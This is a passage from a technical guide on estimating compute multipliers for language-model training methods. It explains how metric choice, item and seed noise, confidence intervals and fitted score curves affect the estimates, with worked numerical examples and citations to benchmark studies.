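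With exact match, the old model scores 0.7⁵ = 17%. The new model scores 77% on one half and 2% on the other, or 40% on average. The old method would need a per-token accuracy of 83% to score 40%, which on the example curve now gives a compute multiplier of 2.4. Exact match gives a lot of weight to improvements on questions a model almost solves, and very little to losses on questions it would have failed anyway.

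Averages of probabilities and of their logarithms can disagree in the same way. Correct-answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on two questions have an average of 0.5, as do probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But the average negative log probability is 0.69 for the first pair and 1.20 for the second, because a single very low probability raises it sharply.

The metrics give different multipliers only if the new method improves performance on some questions more than on others, as a change in training data easily could. If the method shifts every question's curve by 0.3 decades of compute, the new model performs on each question like an old model with twice the compute, so every average gives a multiplier of 2, even when the questions differ in difficulty.

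### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

A further problem is that multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer. The model is correct if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrect if one wrong option has more than 0.4.

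They measured the effect on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely its score rose with training compute across the models of a family. Then they repeated the calculation at each step from the logarithm of the right answer's probability to a pass or fail:

1. With the logarithm of the probability, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test, had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
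2. Converting logarithms to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged, as it must, because on a single question this is a fixed increasing function.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of such questions to about 40%.
4. Recording only whether the right option had the highest probability reduced the correlations further.

The same ordering of metrics held in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics. The Brier score, the squared error of the option probabilities, is continuous but did not fix the problem, so a continuous metric is not always better. Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect either, because a shift of probability between wrong options matters only when one of them competes with the right answer.

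A metric that ignores the wrong options can improve even when the model is no better at distinguishing the right answer from them. Suppose an old model assigns 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to each of three wrong ones, with the rest going to text outside the options. A new model doubles all four. The probability of the right answer has doubled, which suggests a multiplier well above 1. But the right answer still has 40% of the total probability assigned to the options, and accuracy is unchanged. The new model may only be more familiar with the wording of the answers. Magnusson and colleagues similarly suggest that the total probability of all options may reflect exposure to the subject in training.

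### Curve shapes and metrics

An analyst who fits a curve to the reference scores also has to choose a shape that suits the metric, because no single shape suits them all. Magnusson and colleagues describe loss as A/C^α + E, a power of compute that falls towards a constant, and then use an S-shaped curve to turn loss into accuracy. Combining the two does not give a logistic curve in log compute. Zhang and colleagues modelled accuracy directly, comparing several shapes for the upper edge of the scores that models reach after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A logistic curve predicted the scores of later models about as accurately as a more flexible curve did, which is evidence for using it with accuracy but not with other metrics.

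In the exact-match example, fitting the wrong curve biases the multiplier. Exact match does not follow a logistic curve if per-token accuracy does. The old method scores 3.1% at the midpoint's compute and 53% at ten times as much. An analyst who draws a logistic curve through these two points would estimate that a score of 91.3% takes 42 times the midpoint's compute. It actually takes 100 times, so the multiplier would be too small by a factor of 2.4. Interpolating between nearby models on the ladder makes this error much smaller.

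### Whether loss measures the skill that matters

Critics of loss and answer probability accept that these measures are precise but doubt that they capture the skill being tested. A model can predict web pages very well and still reason badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They compared this ranking with the ranking by loss, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on web text. It was no better, at 0.33, for a weighted loss on worked solutions to the test questions, so choosing more relevant text is not enough to make loss a good guide to test performance.

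Post-training is one reason to expect such results. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best post-trained ones on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but far below them in mathematics and instruction following. A multiplier based on the base model's loss would miss those gains.

Work by Patel and colleagues suggests that a model's probabilities do contain the missing information, but that a plain average loses it. They calculated 80 statistics from each model's predictions on worked solutions, such as how often its top guesses included the next token. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a correlation of 0.81. In a separate experiment, they predicted one model's final accuracy from early checkpoints, with about 18 times less training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with the best of their statistics and 5.9 with loss, although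 loss did better on three of the ten.

This reply is only partly convincing for multipliers. Patel and colleagues had to learn the weights from accuracy on other benchmarks, no single statistic worked best everywhere, and the forecasts come from one model's training. They also ranked models rather than measuring horizontal shifts, though their approach could be extended to measure them. The units of a score do not matter, by the invariance result, so any combination of statistics can give a reference curve if it rises with compute along the ladder. The analyst would have to fix the weights before looking at the new model.

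Accuracy remains the most direct evidence that a model can do a task. It is often the only evidence available, because many companies do not publish their models' probabilities. Without probabilities, an analyst who has the written answers can still give partial credit, for example based on edit distance from the correct answer.

### A procedure for comparing metrics

It is best to calculate the multiplier with two or three metrics on the same models.

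1. Choose the metrics before calculating anything. For a multiple-choice test, good candidates are accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and its share of the probability of all listed options. For written answers, use exact match and a measure of partial credit. Add bits per byte on relevant text if the models are open.
2. Build a separate reference curve for each metric, and check that it rises with compute and that the new model's score is within its usable range.
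3. Compare the multipliers, taking their errors into account. The metrics use the same questions, so their errors are related, and overlapping intervals do not prove that the multipliers agree.
4. If they agree, report the most precise one for the task and mention the others. If they disagree, look for the cause.

For example, a new recipe might have a multiplier of 3.0 by answer probability, 1.3 by the right answer's share, and 1.2 by accuracy (interval 1.0 to 1.4). Averaging the three would hide the fact that most of the gain disappears once the wrong options are included. The total probability of all the options would show whether the new model has mainly learned the wording. The table lists this and other common patterns.

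| Disagreement | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability gives a larger multiplier than accuracy | The model has learned the style or subject of the answers | Total probability of all options |
| Exact match gives a larger multiplier than partial credit | The gain is concentrated on questions that were nearly solved | Gains question by question |
| Accuracy gives a larger multiplier than loss | Post-training, or training data close to the benchmark | A new test of the same skill |
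| The multiplier changes with the fitted curve | The curve has the wrong shape for the metric | Interpolation between neighbouring models |

If no check explains the disagreement, the analyst should publish each multiplier with the name of its metric, so that readers comparing multipliers from different benchmarks can see whether they are based on the same kind of score.

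## Counting the noise from test items, answer sampling and training runs

The worked examples so far have counted only the noise from which questions are in the test. Scores also vary for other reasons. A model that chooses its words partly at random may get a question right once and wrong the next time. A different prompt layout can change the result. Retraining the model with another random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and often the order of the training data) would change the score slightly. Scores vary even between the last checkpoints of a single run.

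Simply running the same test again reduces only one kind of noise, the luck in the answers.

| Source of noise | Does repeating the test reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | More questions, or the same questions for both methods |
| Answer sampling | Yes | Using the probability of the right answer |
| Prompt format | Only if the prompts vary | One format for old and new models |
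| Training seed and checkpoint | No | More training runs, or an average over late checkpoints |

### From test size to multiplier error

The standard error used so far, √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions, is the binomial standard error. Most published benchmark scores had no error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this formula and several corrections to it.

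For 30 free-answer questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 points and the local slope of the example curve is 50 points per decade. The error formula gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 9.1/50 = 0.36 decades, or a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table shows the same calculation for other tests, all with a slope parameter of 2.

| Test | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% factor each way |
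|---|---|---|---|
| 30 free-answer questions | 50% | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 198 four-option questions (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 500 free-answer questions | 50% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 14,042 four-option questions (the size of MMLU) | 62.5% | 0.41 | 1.05 |

These factors include only item noise, which comes from the choice of questions and the luck in a single answer to each. They leave out prompt format, training noise and any error in the reference curve. Even without those other errors, only the largest of these tests could reliably detect a multiplier of 1.2. Halving the error, measured in decades of compute, takes four times as many questions.

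### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, assumes that the score's error follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked this assumption with simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The simulated models had true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so some of this shortfall comes from scores near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is poorest. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width.

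Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which is as easy to calculate. For k correct answers out of n, with z = 1.96:

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Suppose a model solves 2 of 30 free-answer questions. The normal interval runs from −2% to 16%, so the multiplier has no lower limit. The Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 21.3%. On the free-answer curve, these ends correspond to 4.6 times less and 4.6 times more compute than the measured score. The two factors are equal because the Wilson interval is symmetric on the logit scale, where a logistic curve is a straight line. For 15 correct out of 30, the Wilson interval gives a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.3 in the table.

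A Bayesian interval performed about equally well in the simulations. If every true score is equally likely beforehand, the true score after k correct answers to n questions follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval runs from the 2.5% point of that distribution to the 97.5% point.

### How far repeated answers help

Suppose a model answers each question K times and the analyst averages the results. Miller splits the variance of the final score into two parts:

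variance of the score = (V_q + V_a/K) / n

V_q measures how much the questions differ in the model's chance of solving them. V_a is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the noise from V_a.

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds. For the test of 30 questions, this would lower the 95% factor from 2.3 to 1.8 with four answers, and to 1.6 at best. Tripling the number of questions reduces the variance as much as sampling unlimited answers per question.

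When a model answers directly, without working through the problem first, the analyst can remove the answer noise by recording the probability the model gives to the right answer. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most likely next word, also removes the noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes what the test measures. In a true/false version of his example, the model would always get a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. V_q triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than with a single random answer, and sampling more answers to each question can't reduce it.

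The share of variance attributed to repeated runs can understate answer noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that differences between repeated runs explained only about 1% of the variance in individual results. But much of the total variance came from differences between benchmarks and between systems, which are not noise in any one model's score. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and luck on single answers is probably part of it.

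### Prompt format

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compared two formats of MMLU. In the standard format, the prompt lists the four options and the model chooses a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format. If both scores followed the example curve, switching formats would change the model's equivalent compute by a factor of 3.3, far more than item noise would on a test this large.

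Ten smaller models, each with 7 billion parameters, averaged 25.9% in the standard format, which is close to chance, and 37.5% in the cloze format. A large model scored lower in the cloze format than in the standard one. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore would not correct for the difference between formats, and each format needs its own reference curve.

Minor changes of wording are easier to treat as noise, because an analyst can write several equivalent prompts and average the scores. If the model samples its answers at random, the variation between prompts includes answer noise, so *Brittlebench* (2026) treats that variation as an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. Averaging runs does not remove the bias from a choice such as the temperature or the scoring method, because every run under that choice has the same bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts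 Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how much the result changes under a different choice.

### Questions that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes independent questions. But reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

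clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. For Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

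When all groups have V questions, a shorter formula gives the factor by which the standard error grows:

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from one group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of school-level word problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. At a score of 50% on the free-answer curve, standard deviations of this size would give 95% factors of 1.3 and 2.3, so the 100 problems from 10 templates would be no more precise than 30 independent questions with one answer each.

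The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the formula predicts an increase by a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was higher, at 3.5, mainly because the draws with 100 templates used up much of a limited pool and so varied less than independent draws would.

Groups matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

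If a test has very few groups, its own results aren't enough to estimate how much the groups differ. Qiu also tried resampling whole groups, a common alternative to the clustered formula. With 10 templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, and with a single software project they never contained it. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the factor above worked better. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ.

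### Two models on the same questions

If the old and new models take the same test, some of the item noise cancels, because an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores and changes the difference between them less. Suppose a new model solves 240 of 400 free-answer questions and an old model with the same compute solves 200. On the example curve, scores of 60% and 50% are 0.20 decades of compute apart, so the multiplier is 1.6.

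Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points for their difference. The 95% interval for the multiplier is then 1.2 to 2.2. A paired analysis uses only the questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails:

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of questions that only the new model solves and c the number that only the old one solves. If b is 71 and c is 31, the standard error is √(102 − 4)/400, or 2.5 points, and the interval for the multiplier narrows to 1.3 to 2.0. To get this reduction, the analyst needs only both models' results on each question. Its size depends on how strongly those results are correlated, and in this example the correlation is 0.5.

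The ordinary paired interval was also too narrow on small tests in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend a Bayesian version. Pairing cannot help if the two scores come from different random subsets of a benchmark's questions.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

A compute multiplier describes a training method, but each method is usually represented by only one model of a given size. To measure how much results vary by chance between training runs, Madaan and colleagues trained their ten 7-billion-parameter models identically except for the random seed that set the initial weights. The table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the item standard error, which is the paper's 95% margin divided by 1.96.

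| Benchmark | Questions | Item standard error (points) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

One standard deviation of seed noise exceeded one standard error of item noise on 5 of the 14 benchmark versions that Madaan and colleagues tested, including MMLU. They concluded that seed variation is generally well below the item margin, but they were comparing one standard deviation with a margin of nearly two standard errors.

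On a large test, training noise can be the main source of error. Adding questions averages out chance differences between two training runs on individual questions, but it does not remove any difference in overall ability. Heineman and colleagues found that on some benchmarks extra questions helped little beyond the first thousand. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy gave less noisy scores than the full set of about 30,000 questions from another test, which was written by a language model.

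Training a large model several times is usually too expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to measure the noise between runs. They trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). This supports using checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't prove that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between runs.

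For four models with up to 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the MMLU score over the last 30 checkpoints was 0.6% to 2.3% of the average score. At a score of 62.5%, that is 0.4 to 1.4 points, or a 95% factor of 1.05 to 1.19 for the multiplier. MMLU's item noise gives a factor of only 1.05. The combined standard error of independent sources of noise is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so at the upper figure item noise would add almost nothing to the total.

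Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces this part of the noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the small models they extrapolated from, the prediction for a larger model improved on 20 of 30 benchmarks. They suggest using about 20 checkpoints to estimate the noise itself, because an estimate from five is usually off by more than 20%.

Measurements from 2026 differ a good deal between settings:

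- For *ReScraper* (2026), researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two text collections. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The gap is real, but from one run on each collection a researcher could easily have found a gap anywhere from 0.002 to 0.023.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short phase of training on artificial bracket sequences before the normal training. At 3 billion parameters, three seeds gave baseline scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The gain from the extra phase, compared within each seed, was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so sharing a seed may cancel some of the noise. Three seeds are too few to be sure.
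- *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) covers the same kind of technique in several languages, with models from 154 million parameters upwards. Here the saving in training text, a quantity close to a compute multiplier, varied widely between three runs of identical setups.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning an existing model, changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the item margin of 3.4 points on a 1,000-question test.

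An analyst who can't repeat the training can take a noise estimate from published runs, as long as the benchmark, model size and type of training are similar. One source is PolyPythias, a set of models trained with multiple seeds, though the largest has 410 million parameters. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses these models to estimate seed noise separately for each question.

### Whether the choice of questions counts as noise

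There is a dispute of principle over whether the choice of test questions adds error to a model's score. One view is that a score on GPQA Diamond has no such error if the claim concerns only that test, because its 198 questions are the whole population. Miller takes the opposite view and treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of similar ones, because the purpose of a test is to measure the underlying skill.

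One formula covers both readings. If n questions are a random sample from a pool of N, and the claim concerns the average score over the pool, the variance due to the choice of questions is multiplied by approximately

1 − n/N.

The finite-population correction for item noise is 0 when the test includes the whole pool, and rises to 1, where the full item noise counts, when the pool is unlimited. Qiu's SWE-bench calculations fall in between because they use 40 tasks to estimate the score on all 500.

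Answer noise counts on either reading. For the test of 30 questions, with a score of 50% and the even spread of difficulty from Miller's example, the 95% factors for the multiplier are:

| Answers per question | Claim about these 30 questions | Claim about the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The narrower reading suits a developer who wants to know which of two recipes does better on a particular benchmark. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the variation between seeds is closer to what that developer needs than the item margin. Defenders of this reading can also argue that the questions are not a random sample, because benchmark authors choose topics, reject questions that are too easy, and sometimes keep only those that current models fail.

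That is a fair objection to Miller's imaginary population, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the skill. Another team testing the same skill would choose different topics and reject different questions, so its results could differ by more than random sampling predicts. The item standard error is therefore better treated as a minimum for the uncertainty in a claim about a skill.

The claim that a new method helps mathematics more than science is about skills, so its error has to include item noise from both tests. Suppose a method's multiplier is 6 on a mathematics test with 30 free-answer questions and 2.5 on a science test with 198 four-option questions. The new model scores 50% on both tests and gives the same answers every time. The first multiplier is 2.4 times the second, and this ratio has no item error if it describes only these two tests.

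If the test questions are treated as samples from mathematics and science, the difference between the two log multipliers has a standard error of √(0.18² + 0.11²) = 0.21 decades. The 95% interval for the ratio of the multipliers runs from 0.9 to 6.2, so the method could help mathematics six times as much as science or help both equally. This interval already assumes an exact reference curve for each test and no training noise. Pairing can't narrow it because the tests have no questions in common.

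## Fitting the score curves and checking that one shift describes them

The intervals calculated so far assume an exact reference curve. In practice, an analyst must estimate the curve from the scores of a few models trained by the old method. The multiplier depends on whether the analyst interpolates or fits a formula, which floor and ceiling the curve has, and whether the new method's curve must have the same slope as the old one. The slope matters most, because only parallel curves have a single multiplier.

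### Interpolating between ladder models

The simplest reference curve joins neighbouring models on the ladder with straight lines. This requires no assumption about the curve's overall shape, but the result depends on the axes. Suppose one old model has the midpoint's compute and scores 62.5%, and the next has ten times as much and scores 91.1%. If a new model scores 80%, the old method needs 3.2 times the midpoint's compute to match it on the example curve.

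| Axes on which the line is straight | Equivalent compute at 80%, relative to the midpoint |
|---|---|
| Score against compute | 6.5 |
| Score against log compute | 4.1 |
| Logit of the rescaled score against log compute | 3.2 |

The logit line is exact only because the example curve is logistic. If the two old models were half an order of magnitude apart in compute, at 1.8 and 5.6 times the midpoint's compute, plotting the score against log compute would give a multiplier of 3.4, which is close enough for most purposes.

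Karypis and colleagues had the same problem with loss, because neighbouring models on their ladder can differ in compute by a factor of ten or more. Loss falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two models lies above the true curve. The old method then seems to need more compute than it does, and the multiplier is too large. Interpolating in log compute, where the curve is straighter, reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

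### Fitting a formula

A fitted curve uses all the ladder's scores, so noise in one score has less influence. But the fit is biased if the formula has the wrong shape. A logistic curve also has up to four unknowns (floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope), and scores from five models aren't enough to estimate all four well.

Zhang and colleagues could estimate all four because they had thousands of models. They fitted a curve to the upper edge of the scores, aiming for 98% of models to lie below it. Among later models, the share below a logistic curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve, 2.8 for a step function and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

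They also tested how many models such a fit needs. Their method selects models that make the curve precise over the whole range of compute, and with about 20% of the full evaluation budget it produced nearly the same curve as testing every model. An analyst who can run only a few evaluations should spread them across the compute range.

### Correcting for chance once

The floor of a multiple-choice test is easier to fix than to estimate, but the analyst has to know whether the published scores already allow for guessing. A good example comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They fitted one equation to 809 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU:

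logit(score) = constant + b × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The slope b is 0.789 logits per decade of compute. An effect that raises the logit by δ is equivalent to δ/b extra decades of compute, so its multiplier is 10^(δ/b).

They use the equation to study how small a model can be and still reach a score of 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, which is 1.7 decades less, or a factor of 50. Since Minitron also scored higher, its multiplier over Flan-UL2 must be more than 50:

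1. The logit gain is logit(0.180) − logit(0.166) = 0.098.
2. Dividing by the slope gives 0.098/0.789 = 0.12 decades.
3. The total shift is 1.70 + 0.12 = 1.82 decades, a multiplier of 67.

Mertens and colleagues had already corrected these MMLU-Pro scores for chance, which is 10% on the ten-option questions that make up most of the benchmark. Correcting them again would double the logit gain.

| Scores | Flan-UL2 | Minitron 4B | Logit gain |
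|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction, if they used a chance level of 10% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 0.07 |
| Corrected once, as published | 16.6% | 18.0% | 0.10 |
| Corrected twice | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.21 |

The slope and the gain must come from the same version of the scores. Dividing the gain of 0.21 by the published slope would give a multiplier of 92 instead of 67.

The paper doesn't state the chance level it used to correct the scores. The true level is slightly above 10%, because some questions have fewer than ten options. The difference hardly matters here, since correcting the raw scores with a chance level of 11% would still give a logit gain of 0.10.

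The slope doesn't matter much either, because the two scores are so close. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the larger and smaller models of the major developers separately and got slopes of 0.467 and 1.096, which would give multipliers of 81 and 62. Comparing models with nearly equal scores therefore makes a multiplier less dependent on the fitted curve.

### Estimating a limit from too few models

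Loss curves also have an unknown limit, the irreducible loss E, which no amount of compute removes because text can't be predicted perfectly. Karypis and colleagues fitted the formula L = A/C^α + E to the five models trained with the unchanged method. At 608 million parameters, this fit gave a multiplier of 1.039 and interpolation gave 1.047, and the two differed by at most 0.009 at any size.

The two estimates differ by 0.009, which is about a quarter of the gain at the largest size, where the interpolated multiplier is 1.034. Their agreement at the best-fitting E, 0.641, also doesn't rule out very different fits, because every E from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted the five losses with a typical error below 0.006. At the largest size, the multiplier is 0.98 if E is 0.3 and 1.12 if E is 1.0. The multiplier of 0.98 can't be right, because the new method had the lower loss at every size.

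The fits differed in quality by about as much as losses vary between training seeds, so another seed could have given a different E. Fitting the old and new methods together with a shared E didn't narrow the range of plausible E values, because nearly parallel curves contain almost the same information about the limit. Narrowing it would take models trained across a wider range of compute, since more models within the same range would add little.

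Karypis and colleagues therefore rely on interpolation and use the fitted formula only as a check. For a benchmark with a short ladder, it is best to fix the floor at chance and the ceiling at an independent estimate, then repeat the calculation with other plausible values. Mertens and colleagues' data could not determine every parameter of their curve, so they likewise fixed the one that makes it asymmetric at several values in turn, and got similar results each time.

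### Why curves with different slopes have no single multiplier

Suppose both methods follow logistic curves with the same floor F and ceiling T, but with midpoints m_old and m_new and slope parameters b_old and b_new. Each method reaches a score s at

x = m + (1/b) × ln((s − F)/(T − s)).

Subtracting the new method's x from the old method's gives the shift at that score:

shift(s) = (m_old − m_new) + (1/b_old − 1/b_new) × ln((s − F)/(T − s)).

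If the slopes are equal, the logarithm's coefficient is zero and the shift is the same at every score. If the slopes differ, no two scores have the same shift, because the logarithm always rises with s. The two curves must then cross somewhere, since the logarithm runs from minus infinity at the floor to plus infinity at the ceiling, and the new method is worse than the old one on one side of the crossing.

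Now suppose the slopes are equal but the old method levels off at a lower ceiling, T_old < T_new. Then

shift(s) = (m_old − m_new) + (1/b) × ln((T_new − s)/(T_old − s)).

This also rises with s, and it grows without bound as s approaches T_old. Above T_old there is no multiplier, because the old method cannot reach that score with any amount of compute. Errors in the answer key limit both methods equally, so a lower ceiling for one of them must come from the method itself.

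The table gives examples of both cases with a floor of 25% and midpoints 0.5 decades apart. In the middle column, the slope parameters are 2 for the old method and 3 for the new one. In the last column, both slope parameters are 2, but the old method's ceiling is 90%.

| Score | Multiplier if the slopes differ | Multiplier if the ceilings differ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 62.5% | 3.2 | 4.5 |
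| 85% | 5.4 | 11 |
| 89% | 6.2 | 50 |
| 95% | 8.7 | none |

With different slopes, the curves cross at 28.6%. An analyst would find no gain by comparing only weak models but a large gain by comparing only strong ones.

### How well real scores follow these curves

Loss follows a smooth curve when all models share one recipe. The power laws that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own training runs explain at least 98% of the variation in loss. Benchmark scores of published models are much more scattered. In the equation of Mertens and colleagues, compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in the logit of the score. Much of the difference must come from mixing hundreds of recipes, so the 53% is little guide to how smooth the curve would be for models of different sizes trained with one recipe.

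Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found benchmark scores noisier and harder to predict than loss, including *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). But on four of the six benchmarks they tested, a curve fitted to the upper edge of the scores in one period also described the upper edge in the next, with the share of models below it within 2 points of the target.

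The main exception was MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems. There the upper edge rose among models with high compute but hardly at all among those with low compute. A horizontal shift can't describe that change, so no single multiplier could summarise the progress.

In the MMLU-Pro data, a shared slope hides large differences in the multiplier. Mertens and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 7.5 for the progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods, which are about a year and a half apart. Applying their formula to the coefficients for each group of models gives very different values.

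| Models | Slope per decade | Period effect | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| 61 of these with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

In the last two rows, large models appear to have gained far more than small ones, but the period effects are imprecise. Even if the slopes were exact, the 95% intervals for the multiplier would run from about 0.25 to 12 for the smaller models and from 4 to 700 for the larger ones, so a multiplier of 7.5 fits both. The two slopes differ by about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. The logit may rise more slowly at high compute because the real ceiling is below 100%, or because the two groups contain different developers and recipes.

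### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can separate these explanations, since the researchers choose the recipe. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 because the two loss curves have different slopes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that loss falls as A/C^a, with an exponent a of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Setting the losses equal shows how the multiplier M depends on the transformer's compute C:

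A_old/(M × C)^0.067 = A_new/C^0.093, so M is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the multiplier 2.4 times as large. By contrast, undoing several later changes to the transformer at once lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the combined multiplier for those changes is almost the same at every scale.

A compute multiplier can shrink and then grow as compute increases. Developers once used a rule from Kaplan and colleagues to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The later "Chinchilla" rule uses more text at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the multiplier between the two rules gives about 5.5 at 10^15 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18 and 3.4 at 10^22. Measuring only at the two ends of that range would miss the dip.

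Scale-dependent gains make extrapolation risky. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total multiplier of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for all the changes from 2012 to 2023 that they could account for. That is about five orders of magnitude more compute than in their own experiments. They also varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to about 36,000 with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million with the coefficient A held fixed instead. The second range is misleading, because changing the exponent while keeping A fixed pivots the curve around 1 FLOP, so it no longer passes through the measured losses. Anyone who tests a different slope should pivot the curve around a point inside the data.

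A short extrapolation is much safer. In the work on LeRoPE, the new method's largest model had a lower loss than any model on the old method's ladder, so Karypis and colleagues extended the ladder's last straight segment. The true curve flattens beyond that point, so the old method would need more compute than the straight line suggests, and their multiplier of 1.034 is a conservative estimate. The same is true of a benchmark score near the ceiling, but near the floor the score curve steepens as compute increases, so extending a straight line would overstate the multiplier.

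The apparent rate of progress also depends on which old method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The multiplier for these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### Tests for parallel curves in drug and vaccine research

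In drug testing, the counterpart of the compute multiplier is relative potency, and laboratories that measure it have explicit rules for deciding whether a single number is justified.

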